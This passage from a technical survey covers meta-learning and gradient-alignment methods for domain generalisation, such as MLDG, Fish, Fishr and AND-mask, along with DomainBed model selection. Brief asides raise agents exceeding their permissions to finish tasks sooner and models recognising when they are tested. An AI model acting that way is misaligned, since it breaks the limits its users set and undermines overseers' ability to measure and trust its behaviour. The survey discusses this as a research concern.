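Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, explain why. The gradient of the inner product F′ · G′ is F″G′ + G″F′. The first-order update keeps the second term, because G′(θ′) ≈ G′(θ) − αG″F′. If the two sets of data exchange roles at random, the two terms are equal on average, so the first-order update still rewards agreement, at half the strength. Nichol and colleagues derived this for batches from one task, but the algebra is the same when the batches come from different domains.

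They also introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. It takes k ordinary training steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. With k = 1, this is pooled training. With more steps, each later step starts from weights that the earlier steps have changed, and this alone produces an inner-product term. When αk is small, the term's strength relative to the ordinary gradient is 2(k − 1)α in MAML, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and ½(k − 1)α in Reptile. Fish, described in the next section, uses the same effect across domains.

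The shortcut may be less reliable for models trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) trained route planners this way and found that Reptile's update poorly approximated the second-derivative term.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues first tried MLDG on a toy problem with eight training domains, each with a class boundary that was a curved variation on the same diagonal line. Training on the pooled domains produced a curved boundary, while MLDG produced a nearly straight one.

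They then used PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, on three styles at a time and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.24% with pooled training and 70.01% with MLDG. More than half of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.08% to 58.96%. Accuracy on each of the other styles rose by between 1.3 and 2.6 points.

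With α = 0, which removes the trial step, the average was 67.93%, so the trial step accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.8 points. The remaining 0.7 is the difference between two versions of what is essentially pooled training, and gives a rough idea of how much such results vary for other reasons. A variant that rewards the cosine between the gradients, and so ignores their lengths, reached only 68.43%, less than the original, which suggests that agreement in direction is not the whole explanation.

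The other two experiments used control tasks. In Cart-Pole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. Li and colleagues created nine domains with different pole lengths, trained on six chosen at random and tested on the other three. A second version varied both pole length and cart mass. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must swing back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, and the domains differ in hill height. An attempt counts as a failure after 20,000 steps, and successful attempts lose one point per step. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

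| Training method | Cart-Pole, new pole lengths | Cart-Pole, new lengths and masses | Mountain Car, failure rate | Mountain Car, return when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random domain | 133.74 ± 6.79 | 98.22 ± 20.35 | 0.55 | −191.07 |
| Pooled training | 97.39 ± 73.49 | 144.21 ± 9.23 | 0.05 | −141.35 |
| MLDG | 165.34 ± 3.38 | 170.81 ± 9.90 | 0.05 | −125.73 |
| MLDG, cosine variant | 129.56 ± 2.51 | 147.76 ± 4.41 | 0 | −311.80 |
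| MLDG, gradient-norm variant | 175.25 ± 3.16 | 164.97 ± 8.45 | 1 | none |

The largest gap, on new pole lengths, is the hardest to interpret. Pooled training did worse there than training on a single random domain for the same number of games, and its results varied enormously between repeats. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, the standard error is about 23 points and the gap of 68 is probably real. But much of the gap may come from pooled runs that failed to learn at all, in which case MLDG helped partly by stabilising training. The second version of Cart-Pole is a fairer comparison because pooled training was stable there, and the gap was about 27 points.

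In Mountain Car, MLDG failed exactly as often as pooled training, and its only advantage was speed when it succeeded. The gradient-norm variant, which was the best method on new pole lengths, failed every time. This variant replaces the meta-test loss with the squared length of the meta-test gradient, because a good solution should need no further change. But the gradient is also small when a bad policy has stopped improving, which may explain the failures.

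### How close the control tasks come to an agent's behaviour

Cart-Pole and Mountain Car are the closest early analogues of trained behaviour under changed conditions. A policy's actions determine what it observes next, so small errors can build up in a way they cannot in image classification. The change is also hidden. In Cart-Pole, the policy observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, but not the pole's length. The goal stays the same, and the policy gets no practice in the new setting. An agent that must respect its limits in an unfamiliar deployment is in a similar position.

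The Cart-Pole policy is still far simpler than a language model. It receives four numbers, chooses between two actions and has 50 hidden units. The unseen conditions were also mild. With six of nine evenly spaced pole lengths in training, on average about 70% of the held-out lengths would lie between two training lengths. A language model's deployments differ in far more ways, and nothing in Cart-Pole corresponds to a model recognising that it is being tested or to a person searching for settings where it fails.

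The Cart-Pole score also measures the trained behaviour directly, since a policy may balance a pole of unfamiliar length badly but never earns more by dropping it. An agent, however, may finish its task sooner by exceeding its permissions, so its success rate can rise while its compliance falls. Developers would have to score compliance separately, and any violations they missed would distort both F and G.

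Another obstacle is that MLDG needs extra experience in reinforcement learning. For each update, it has to run temporary weights in the meta-test domains to collect new experience, and then discard those weights. This takes little time in the cart-pole task, but an agent whose sessions last hours would need a second set of sessions for every update.

### Larger networks and harder shifts

A more recent test, on larger networks, comes from speech deepfake detection. The task is to tell synthetic speech from real recordings, and each method of faking speech is a domain. Researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it rejects real speech.

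Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DGS-MLDG*, trained a detector on 22 domains. On datasets outside the training collections, MLDG's error rates were on average 2.53% lower, in relative terms, than with pooled training. On one set of real-world recordings, for example, the error rate fell only from 6.71% to 6.47%. MLDG was slightly worse on the two tests closest to the training data.

MLDG's advantage over pooled training is even less certain when both train on the same noise-augmented recordings. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, compared the two using two detectors and three test sets, and MLDG had the lower error rate in only one of the six comparisons. They attribute this to conflict between the meta-train and meta-test gradients. When the simulated shift was large, these gradients had a negative inner product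 in more than 43% of iterations, even though MLDG's objective rewards agreement between them. They therefore removed the part of each conflicting meta-test gradient that opposed a running average of the meta-train gradients. This version beat pooled training in all six comparisons.

The same paper argues that the simulated shift has to be substantial. Both runs in its pilot experiment used three attack types as meta-train domains. Accuracy on a separate set of test recordings was 67.08% when the meta-test domains were similar attacks from the same collection, and 95.04% when they came from a different collection. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the test recordings also came from that different collection and the second run had therefore trained on much more relevant data. Pooled training on the same six attack types would have been the proper control.

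*Domain generalization through meta-learning* (Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) lists too little variety among the training tasks as one of the main problems for meta-learning methods, along with target domains that are far from all the training domains.

Another result makes the standard explanation of MLDG less convincing. In their paper on trajectory perturbation, Qin and colleagues add a second movement to the trial step, of fixed length ρ and in the direction that raises the meta-train loss. The temporary weights are then

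θ′ = θ − (α − ρ/‖F′‖) · F′,

where ‖F′‖ is the length of the gradient. They used α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, so the whole step goes uphill whenever ‖F′‖ is below 10, which is probably common once the loss is small. An uphill step reverses the sign of the inner-product term and penalises agreement. Yet this version had lower error rates than MLDG in all eight comparisons, though with only one random seed. If most of the steps did go uphill, the improvement must have another source, perhaps that the method finds weights whose loss changes little when they move slightly.

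### Later forms

Several later methods keep the simulated shift but use it to learn something different. *MetaReg* (Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) uses it to learn a penalty on the weights, Σᵢ φᵢ|θᵢ|, where φᵢ sets how strongly training penalises weight i. The algorithm picks two domains, takes several training steps on the first with the penalty included, and measures the loss on the second without it. It then adjusts φ rather than θ to reduce that loss. Once φ has been learned, the developer freezes it and trains a new model on all the domains with the penalty.

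The penalty covers only the last part of the network. *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers* (2021), which applies the method to particle physics, explains that tracking second derivatives through many steps takes too much memory in a large model.

*Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features* (Dou, Castro and colleagues, 2019) introduces MASF, which keeps MLDG's split and trial step but replaces the meta-test loss with two others. Dou and colleagues object that an ordinary classification loss depends only on the final class probabilities and gives little guidance about the features beneath them. The first new loss trains the model to confuse classes in the same way in every domain, so that a dog resembles a horse more than a house in cartoons as well as in photographs. The second pulls together the features of examples from the same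 class across domains. Both losses need a fixed list of classes, and an agent's possible actions do not form such a list. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) splits the training tasks by class as well as by domain, so that a model can better recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

Arithmetic meta-learning changes how the final update weights the steps taken in each domain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) that agreement between gradients does not determine a single direction. Suppose an algorithm takes one step in each of three domains in turn, changing the model's parameters by g₁, g₂ and g₃. Any weighted sum of these changes produces an inner-product term. Earlier methods weight them equally, which moves the original parameters towards the end of the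 path. Wang and colleagues use weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which moves the parameters towards the average of the three points reached along the path. If the algorithm trains long enough in each domain for each point to be near that domain's optimum, this average lies in the middle of the three optima.

On five image benchmarks, the method averaged 65.0% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for pooled training, 63.6% for MLDG and 63.9% for Fish. Part of this advantage comes from the optimiser. On Office-Home, a benchmark of household and office objects, switching Fish's outer update to Adam raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 69.0%. With the same optimiser, the arithmetic weights reached 69.4%, only 0.4 points more.

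Averaging the weights over a long stretch of training, which requires no domain information, also had a larger effect than the new update. In Wang and colleagues' own reruns, it raised pooled training from 63.6% to 65.9%, higher than arithmetic meta-learning reached without averaging. With averaging, arithmetic meta-learning reached 66.7%, 0.8 points above pooled training.

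## Gradient alignment: looking for updates that help every domain

MLDG increases agreement between the domains' gradients only as a by-product of its trial step. Other methods do so directly, either by adding a term for agreement to the loss or by blocking updates where the gradients conflict. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from small constructed problems and image classification, and none of the experiments below trained a language model to accept oversight.

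### The inner product as an objective, and Fish

Shi and colleagues call their objective inter-domain gradient matching (IDGM). It subtracts a reward for agreement from the pooled loss:

L(θ) − γ · (the average of Gᵢ · Gⱼ over all pairs of training domains),

where γ sets the size of the reward. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of domains, but the sum over all pairs equals ½(‖ΣGₛ‖² − Σ‖Gₛ‖²), which takes only one pass through the domains. The expensive part is minimising the objective, because the gradient of a product of gradients contains second derivatives.

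Fish is a cheaper algorithm that approximates IDGM. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ to temporary weights θ̃.
2. Put the training domains in random order.
3. For each domain in turn, draw a batch and take an ordinary training step of size α on the copy.
4. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

No inner product appears in these steps. It arises as it does in Reptile, from taking the steps in sequence. Suppose there are two domains and domain 1 comes first. The gradient for domain 2 is then approximately G₂ − αH₂G₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, so the copy moves by

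−α(G₁ + G₂) + α²H₂G₁.

If domain 2 comes first, the last term is α²H₁G₂ instead. Both orders are equally likely, so the term averages ½α²(H₂G₁ + H₁G₂), which is ½α² times the gradient of G₁ · G₂. Fish's average update therefore follows the pooled gradient to reduce the loss and also moves slightly in the direction that increases the inner product.

For S domains and small steps, this is equivalent to IDGM with γ = α(S − 1)/4. With three domains and α = 0.001, γ is only 0.0005. Shi and colleagues also derived a version that controls the strength of the reward separately, but found that changing the strength made little difference.

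"Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization" tests whether the domain labels matter to its method, Fish, on a synthetic task of telling squares from ovals. Each training domain has its own two colours, one for each shape, and the test domain assigns the training colours to the shapes at random. With ten training domains, Fish reached 100% accuracy. A version that grouped the examples at random instead of by domain stayed at 50%, which is chance. So did Reptile, which rewards agreement between gradients only within a domain. Pooled training was also close to chance with up to 20 domains, but with 40 or more it reached 95%, nearly as high as Fish with ten.

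Domain labels mattered less on PACS, a dataset that includes photographs and drawings. Fish and pooled training both reached 85.5%, and Fish with random groups reached 83.9%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish struggles to beat pooled training when there are very many domains, such as thousands of individual product reviewers.

### Where the 97%, 57% and 93% come from

In the four-feature example from the first section, pooled training scored 97% on the training domains and 57% on the test domain. Fish scored 93% on both. The figures follow from the mix of examples, which is the same in every domain:

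| Share of examples | Features that are on | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | always no |
| 40% | feature 1 and the domain's own cue | always yes |
| 10% | feature 1 only | yes for 30% of them, no for 70% |

A model that predicts yes whenever feature 1 is on gets 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% right in every domain. A model that uses a domain's own cue gets 50 + 40 + 7 = 97% right in that domain. In a domain where that cue is never on, it misses all the examples in the second row and gets 50 + 0 + 7 = 57% right.

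The test domain's cue, feature 4, is never on in training, so the trained models give it no weight. They make the same prediction for the 40% of test examples with features 1 and 4 on as for examples with only feature 1 on, so the test score depends on that prediction. In training, "no" is correct for 70% of examples with only feature 1 on, and the model from pooled training predicts "no". The model trained with Fish predicts "yes", so it scores 4 points lower than the pooled model in training and 36 points higher in the test domain.

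The inner product helps here because feature 2 is never on in the second training domain and feature 3 is never on in the first. The gradient for each of these two features' weights is therefore zero in at least one domain, so they add nothing to the product, and only feature 1 and the constant term can raise it.

However, the published weights make this demonstration less convincing than the accuracies suggest. Fish's weights were 0.4 for feature 1 and 0.2 for each training cue, with a constant of −0.4. If the model is a logistic regression, its predicted probability of yes lies between 40% and 55% for every kind of training example, so it barely separates yes from no. On the decisive input, the rounded weights give both Fish and pooled training a probability within about three percentage points of 50%. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, repeated the test with their own method,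 described below, and also scored 93% on both, but their weights give a probability of yes of about 80% on the decisive input.

### Penalising the differences between gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) penalises disagreement instead of rewarding agreement. It comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi's *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (2020). Write Ḡ for the average of the domain gradients. IGA minimises

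(1/S) Σₛ Lₛ(θ − αḠ) + λ · (1/S) Σₛ ‖Gₛ − Ḡ‖².

The first part is the pooled loss after one trial step along the average gradient. The second is the variance of the domain gradients, summed over all the weights. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives a simpler version that uses the ordinary losses and no trial step.

A linear example in Koyama and Yamaguchi's paper shows that the trial step matters. The answer is Y = X₁ + noise, and the cue is X₂ = eY + noise, where e differs between domains. The model predicts θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ and is trained with squared loss. At the invariant predictor, θ = (1, 0), the gradient is (0, −2e), which differs between domains. The domain gradients are equal only at θ = (2, 0), where each is (2, 0) and the predictions are twice as large as they should be. From there, a trial step with α = ½ moves θ back to (1, 0). The plain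 form has no such step, so with a very large λ it would keep the doubled predictions.

On Colored MNIST, IGA's accuracy in its worst domain was 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for pooled training. On a set of linear tests, its results were almost the same as those of pooled training. According to Shi and colleagues, this can happen when one set of weights is optimal in every training domain, because all the gradients there are zero, and so is IGA's penalty. The penalty then does not move the model away from the pooled solution, even if that solution relies on cues.

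IGA is also hard to scale. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of each domain's gradient, so the penalty includes noise as well as real disagreement between domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi had to use all the data in every step and could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches. Needing all the data in every step would be a serious obstacle to training a language model.

### Blocking the updates on which domains disagree

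AND-mask changes the update but not the loss. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, argue that averaging gradients acts like a logical OR, because a pattern in one domain can change the weights even if the other domains do not share it. The resulting model may be a patchwork of separate solutions. They wanted a logical AND, which the geometric mean provides. If the loss has a curvature of 0.05 along some weight in one domain and 1 in another, the ordinary mean is 0.525 and the geometric mean is 0.22. Using the geometric mean would slow training in directions where the domains differ.

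But a geometric mean of gradients is undefined when their signs differ, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the size of each update anyway. AND-mask therefore uses only the signs. It applies the average gradient to weight j if

|Σₛ sign(Gₛⱼ)| ≥ τS,

and sets that weight's gradient to zero otherwise. With ten domains and τ = 0.8, nine must agree.

This filter is very effective against noise. If the signs are random, the chance that all of them agree is 25% for three domains and 0.2% for ten. Parascandolo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by shuffling all the labels and treating each photograph as its own domain. A network trained in the ordinary way memorised the random labels, but even a slightly raised threshold prevented this. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned the task.

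The experiment that came closest to testing an agent's behaviour used CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The researchers trained a network to copy a strong player on 64 levels and tested it on 2,000 others. The masked version had a lower test loss, though the comparison used the ten best of 1,024 runs per method.

The mask can also block too many updates. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (*SAND-mask*, 2021) describe "dead zones", where the mask removes the gradient and a weight stops moving. They found that AND-mask escapes these zones largely through the optimiser's momentum, which continues earlier updates, and that its results depend heavily on the starting weights. AND-mask is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny gradient with the wrong sign counts as much as a large one.

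SAND-mask replaces the on-off rule with a factor that can take any value from 0 to 1:

mⱼ = max(0, tanh[(|average sign| − τ) / σⱼ²]),

where σⱼ² is the variance of the domain gradients for weight j divided by the square of their average. The factor is close to 1 when the gradients agree in both sign and size. This did not always help. On a synthetic task with a shared spiral pattern and simpler cues that differ by domain, AND-mask reached 88.0% and SAND-mask only 49.2%, with hyperparameters chosen on the training domains. Shahtalebi and colleagues also point out that neither mask tells the optimiser when to stop. Training continues to reduce the loss even after further progress has begun to harm generalisation.

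### One small problem for all these methods

A problem with two weights makes the differences easier to see. Let u be the weight on an invariant feature and v the weight on a cue, and suppose the losses in two training domains are

A = ½(u − 1)² + ½(v − 1)²,
B = ½(u − 1)² + ½(v + 1)².

The loss is lowest at u = 1 in both domains, but at v = 1 in A and v = −1 in B. The cue is therefore useful in both domains, but with opposite signs, so the solution to look for is u = 1, v = 0.

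| Method | Where training leads |
|---|---|
| Pooled training, equal shares | u = 1, v = 0 |
| Pooled training, 75% A and 25% B | u = 1, v = 0.5 |
| IDGM with the raw inner product | u = 1, v = 0 if γ is below ½; no minimum if γ is above ½ |
| Fish with small steps | u = 1, v close to 0 |
| IGA | u = 1, v = 0 |
| AND-mask or SAND-mask | u = 1, v unchanged if it starts between −1 and 1 |

Pooled training already finds the solution when the domains have equal shares of the data, because their gradients on v cancel. Unequal shares prevent this cancellation, but weighting the domains equally restores it.

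The gradients are (u − 1, v − 1) and (u − 1, v + 1), so their inner product is (u − 1)² + v² − 1. IDGM's objective becomes

(½ − γ) · [(u − 1)² + v²] + ½ + γ.

When γ is below ½, the reward makes the bowl shallower without moving its lowest point. Above ½, the bowl turns upside down, and the objective falls without limit as the weights move away from the solution, because the gradients and their product keep growing. Shi and colleagues prevented this by normalising the product when they optimised IDGM directly.

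Dividing the product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so the objective can no longer fall without limit. But the normalised objective can favour the wrong weights. At the desired solution, the gradients are (0, −1) and (0, 1), so their cosine is −1 and the objective is ½ + γ. Just beyond v = 1, both gradients point the same way, so their cosine is 1 and the objective is close to 1 − γ. If γ is above ¼, the second value is lower, and the objective favours weights that fit domain A perfectly and domain B badly.

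IGA has no effect here. The two gradients differ by (0, 2) whatever the weights are, so the penalty is constant and only the pooled loss affects the updates.

AND-mask always updates u, because its gradient has the same sign in both domains. The gradients for v have opposite signs whenever v is between −1 and 1, so if v starts at 0.9, it stays there. SAND-mask also leaves v unchanged, because two opposite signs average to 0, which makes its factor 0 for any threshold. Starting the weights near zero would hide this problem, since v would then stay near zero.

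The masks also depend on how the network represents its features. Suppose the trained weights are instead p = u + v and q = u − v, which let the model compute exactly the same functions. At u = 0.5, v = 0, the gradients for p are −0.75 in domain A and 0.25 in domain B, and the gradients for q are 0.25 and −0.75. The signs conflict for both weights, so AND-mask freezes the whole model before it has learned the invariant feature. Koyama and Yamaguchi observed this kind of failure in linear tests with five training domains. On one test, AND-mask's error rate was zero when each input was a separate feature and 46% when the inputs were mixtures of features. Individual weights in a language model are unlikely to correspond neatly to individual features, so this is a strong objection to the masks.

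### Fishr: comparing how gradients vary within a domain

IDGM, IGA and the masks all reduce each domain to its average gradient. Fishr also uses the spread around that average. For each weight, it computes the variance of the gradients across the examples in domain s, which gives a list of variances vₛ. With v̄ as the average of these lists, the objective is

L(θ) + λ · (1/S) Σₛ ‖vₛ − v̄‖².

Ramé and colleagues first train without the penalty so that the network learns useful features, and then add it. They smooth the variances over successive batches and, on the larger networks, compute them only for the last layer. This added 2.7% to the training time on PACS.

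The argument for Fishr starts from the inconsistency score that Parascandolo and colleagues introduced. The score is defined over the region of weights that can be reached from trained weights θ* without changing the loss in domain A by more than a small amount ε. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of domains A and B, between B's loss anywhere in that region and A's loss at θ*. A high score means that weights that perform about equally well in one domain can perform very differently in another.

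Near θ*, Ramé and colleagues split this score into two parts:

[L_B(θ*) − L_A(θ*)] + ε · maxᵢ (λᵢᴮ / λᵢᴬ),

where λᵢᴬ and λᵢᴮ are the curvatures of the two losses along weight i. If the curvature along some weight is 0.05 in A and 1 in B, a move that raises A's loss by 0.01 raises B's loss by 0.2. The score is therefore low when the domains have similar losses and similar curvatures.

These curvatures, the diagonal of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), take too much computation to calculate at every training step, so Fishr uses the gradient variance instead. The constant term of a yes-or-no classifier illustrates why. If the model predicts yes with probability p, the gradient for an example is p − y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the curvature is p(1 − p). When the predicted probability is right, the gradient variance is also p(1 − p). With p = 0.9, both are 0.09.

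The substitution fails when the model's probabilities are wrong. If the model gives yes a 90% probability but only half of the answers are yes, the curvature is still 0.09, while the variance is 0.25. This overconfidence is common where a cue is weaker than it was on average in training. However, the approximation was very good on Colored MNIST, where the cosine similarity between the variances and the curvatures was above 0.996 in both training domains for a network trained on the pooled data.

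Matching the constant term's squared gradients across domains amounts to matching the domains' squared errors. This part of Fishr is therefore close to V-REx, a simpler method that penalises differences between domain losses.

Fishr reached 69.6% accuracy on Colored MNIST in training and 71.2% in the test domain, compared with 86.4% and 14.0% for pooled training. The differences between the domains' losses and curvatures nearly disappeared under Fishr, as the theory predicts, but its loss surface remained quite sharp. The pooled model had a flatter surface and did far worse in the test domain, so flatness alone cannot explain good generalisation here. When Ramé and colleagues removed the deliberate label errors, so that shape predicted the answer perfectly, pooled training reached 91.8% and Fishr between 93.5% and 95.3%. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore depends on labels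 that make colour more reliable than shape.

The proof assumes that ε is small and that each domain's loss is a quadratic bowl near θ*, curving upwards in every direction. The simple formula with curvature ratios also treats the weights as independent. Most importantly, the proof assumes that θ* is a minimum in every training domain. The two-weight problem violates this assumption, since A and B have their minima at different values of v. Their curvatures are identical, so matching curvature cannot help. Only the difference between the losses, A − B = −2v, identifies v = 0.

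Even where the assumptions hold, the proof covers only the score on the training domains. It doesn't show that a low score leads to good performance on other domains, which is a separate hypothesis. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives more theoretical support. It brings IRM, gradient matching and Hessian matching into one framework and proves that aligning the derivatives improves a measure of how well a model transfers between domains. Its algorithm aligns gradients and Hessians with a closed-form formula, which avoids the repeated passes through the network that make earlier methods slow.

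### Recent attempts to repair the weaknesses

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, question whether Fish actually aligns gradients. They tracked the angles between its updates and the gradients of the individual domains on Colored MNIST and PACS. The angles fluctuated considerably, and the updates agreed with the domain gradients no better than in pooled training. They attribute this to the sequential steps, which pull the copy towards one domain after another. Shi and colleagues had found that Fish raised the normalised inner product on their coloured shapes, so the effect may depend on the data.

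Their alternative, POGM, trains a separate copy of the model in each domain from the same starting weights and records each copy's change hᵢ. It then looks for a combined update d that maximises the smallest product hᵢ · d, so that the domain that benefits least does as well as it can. The update must stay within κ‖h̄‖ of the average change h̄, which is roughly the pooled update. As κ approaches zero, POGM becomes pooled training.

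In the two-weight problem with u = 1 and v = 0.5, the average gradient pulls v towards 0. That harms domain A, so POGM multiplies its step by 1 − κ. For κ below 1, it still reaches v = 0, whereas AND-mask would have stopped. The limit on the search prevents the runaway behaviour of the raw inner product, but it also keeps POGM close to pooled training, even when pooled training is moving towards a shared cue.

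Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, raise that objection to alignment in general: the direction on which the domains agree may itself come from a spurious cue. Their optimiser, GENIE, uses the one-step generalisation ratio instead. This is the expected fall in loss on a fresh sample after one training step, divided by the expected fall on the sample used for the step. For ordinary gradient descent with n examples it equals

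Σⱼ Wⱼ · n·rⱼ / (1 + n·rⱼ),

where Wⱼ is weight j's share of the total squared gradient and rⱼ is its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average gradient divided by the variance across examples. With 100 examples, a weight with rⱼ = 0.01 contributes half of its share and a weight with rⱼ = 1 contributes 99%.

GENIE rescales the updates so that every weight contributes equally to the ratio, which prevents a few highly predictive weights from dominating. It also adds noise and randomly drops some updates. Cho and colleagues prove that the rescaling gives at least as high a ratio as ordinary gradient descent does. They based the design on a conjecture that an even spread across weights leads to better generalisation.

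A more important limitation here is that both samples come from the same distribution, so the ratio measures how well a step carries over to more data of the same kind. It cannot expose a cue that holds throughout training, such as the monitoring notice in the earlier example. GENIE does not use domain labels, so it would also fail to detect that a cue's strength varies between domains.

### From agreement in training to an unseen domain

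A positive inner product describes only small steps from the current weights, and only the domains being compared. For an unseen domain with gradient G_new, a small step along the average training gradient changes the loss by approximately

−α · (Ḡ · G_new).

The developer cannot compute this, because G_new is unknown. But if G_new is a weighted sum of the training gradients with no negative weights, and every pair of training gradients has a positive inner product, the loss in the new domain will fall. G_new is such a sum when, for instance, the new domain is a mixture of the training domains.

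The theoretical guarantees cover similar cases. Do and colleagues' bound applies to targets that are mixtures of the training domains (their convex hull). Koyama and Yamaguchi also allow slightly negative coefficients. If a cue is right 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in another, coefficients of 2 and −1 describe a domain where it is right 70% of the time. The penalty needed for their bound grows as the range of allowed coefficients widens. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which introduces a different method also abbreviated to IGA, gives a bound with two terms. Alignment lowers one but cannot change the other, which is a distance between training and test data like the one in Zheng's bound.

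Outside that range, perfect gradient agreement can be harmful. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example, suppose e is 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other, and the model is already the invariant predictor, θ = (1, 0). The gradients are (0, −2) and (0, −4), which point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and AND-mask keeps the update. A descent step of size 0.01 using their average lowers the two losses by about 0.06 and 0.12 by putting weight on the cue. In an unseen domain with e = −1, the gradient is (0, 2), and the same step raises the loss by about 0.06.

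For a developer training an agent, the inner product is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the gradients from coding sessions and customer-service chats, for example, have a clearly negative inner product, training on one undoes some of what the model learned from the other, and the developer can look for the cause. The inner product becomes less informative as training succeeds, because the gradients shrink towards zero and a few unusual examples can determine their signs.

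## Selecting a model and comparing the methods fairly

Developers must choose settings for every objective in the last two sections, such as the length of MLDG's trial step or the strength of Fishr's penalty. They must also choose a learning rate and a checkpoint (the state of the weights at some point in training). Normally they try several combinations and keep the one that does best on fresh data from the domain where the model will be used, but in domain generalisation they have no such data.

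Any rule for choosing a model assumes something about how the unseen domain relates to the training domains, and that assumption can be as wrong as the assumption behind a training objective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat model selection as part of the learning problem and consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to tune it. Some earlier papers omitted this, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had tuned on the test data.

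### Three selection rules

To compare methods under equal conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of data sets, algorithms and selection rules. It has three rules.

Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, combines these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the unseen domain resembles the training domains.

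Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates the move to a new domain. With three training domains, the developer trains three models for each combination of settings, leaving out a different domain each time, and averages each model's accuracy on its omitted domain. The developer then trains a final model on all three domains with the best combination. This method assumes that all domains, including the unseen one, are random draws from a common source, and that average performance is the goal. It also takes several times as much compute as training one model per combination, and the best settings may differ for the final model because it trains on one more domain than each trial model.

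Test-domain validation, known as the oracle, picks the model that does best on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject this as a way to benchmark methods, since a real developer could not do it, but include it to estimate how much a better selection rule might gain. To limit the advantage, they evaluate each algorithm on the test domain only 20 times, once per combination of settings, and use only the final checkpoint. Because of those limits, an oracle score can be too low as well as too high.

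They also chose models on one fifth of the test domain's data and measured accuracy on the rest, which avoids the further bias of reporting the same score that was used to choose the model. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each measured score has a standard error of one point. The highest score will be about 71.9% on average, so a developer who reports it will typically overstate the model's accuracy by almost two points.

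### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets, using all three rules. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated everything three times with new random choices, so that a lucky search would not be mistaken for a better method. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

The table gives average percentage accuracy in the unseen domains. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, leave out Colored MNIST.

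| Selection rule | Pooled training, all seven | MLDG, all seven | Pooled training, other six | MLDG, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Leaving one domain out | 63.8 | 64.2 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| Test-domain oracle | 68.9 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

Under every selection rule, MLDG scored within half a point of pooled training, and no other algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, had the highest average under training-domain validation. MMD, another feature-matching method, had the highest average under the other two rules.

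The baseline, pooled training, had improved a great deal. On PACS, the benchmark of four drawing and photographic styles, it reached 85.7%, above the previous best published result for any method, 84.5%. MLDG scored 84.8% there, compared with 70.0% in its original experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and careful tuning explain most of the improvement in pooled training. If the same is true of MLDG, those choices explain most of its gain of about 15 points, which is more than the 2.8 points its objective originally gained over pooled training.

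This does not prove the special objectives are useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that some, given similar care, might still beat pooled training. They also question whether the data sets are realistic, because somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would normally just label a few.

### How the rule decides the winner on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape in the two usual training domains but is nearly always wrong in the test domain. On a validation set from the training domains, a model that uses only colour therefore scores about 85%, while one that uses only shape scores about 75%. Selecting models by this validation accuracy rejects those that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find.

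These are the accuracies in the domain with reversed colours:

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leaving one domain out | Test-domain oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| MLDG | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.4 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |

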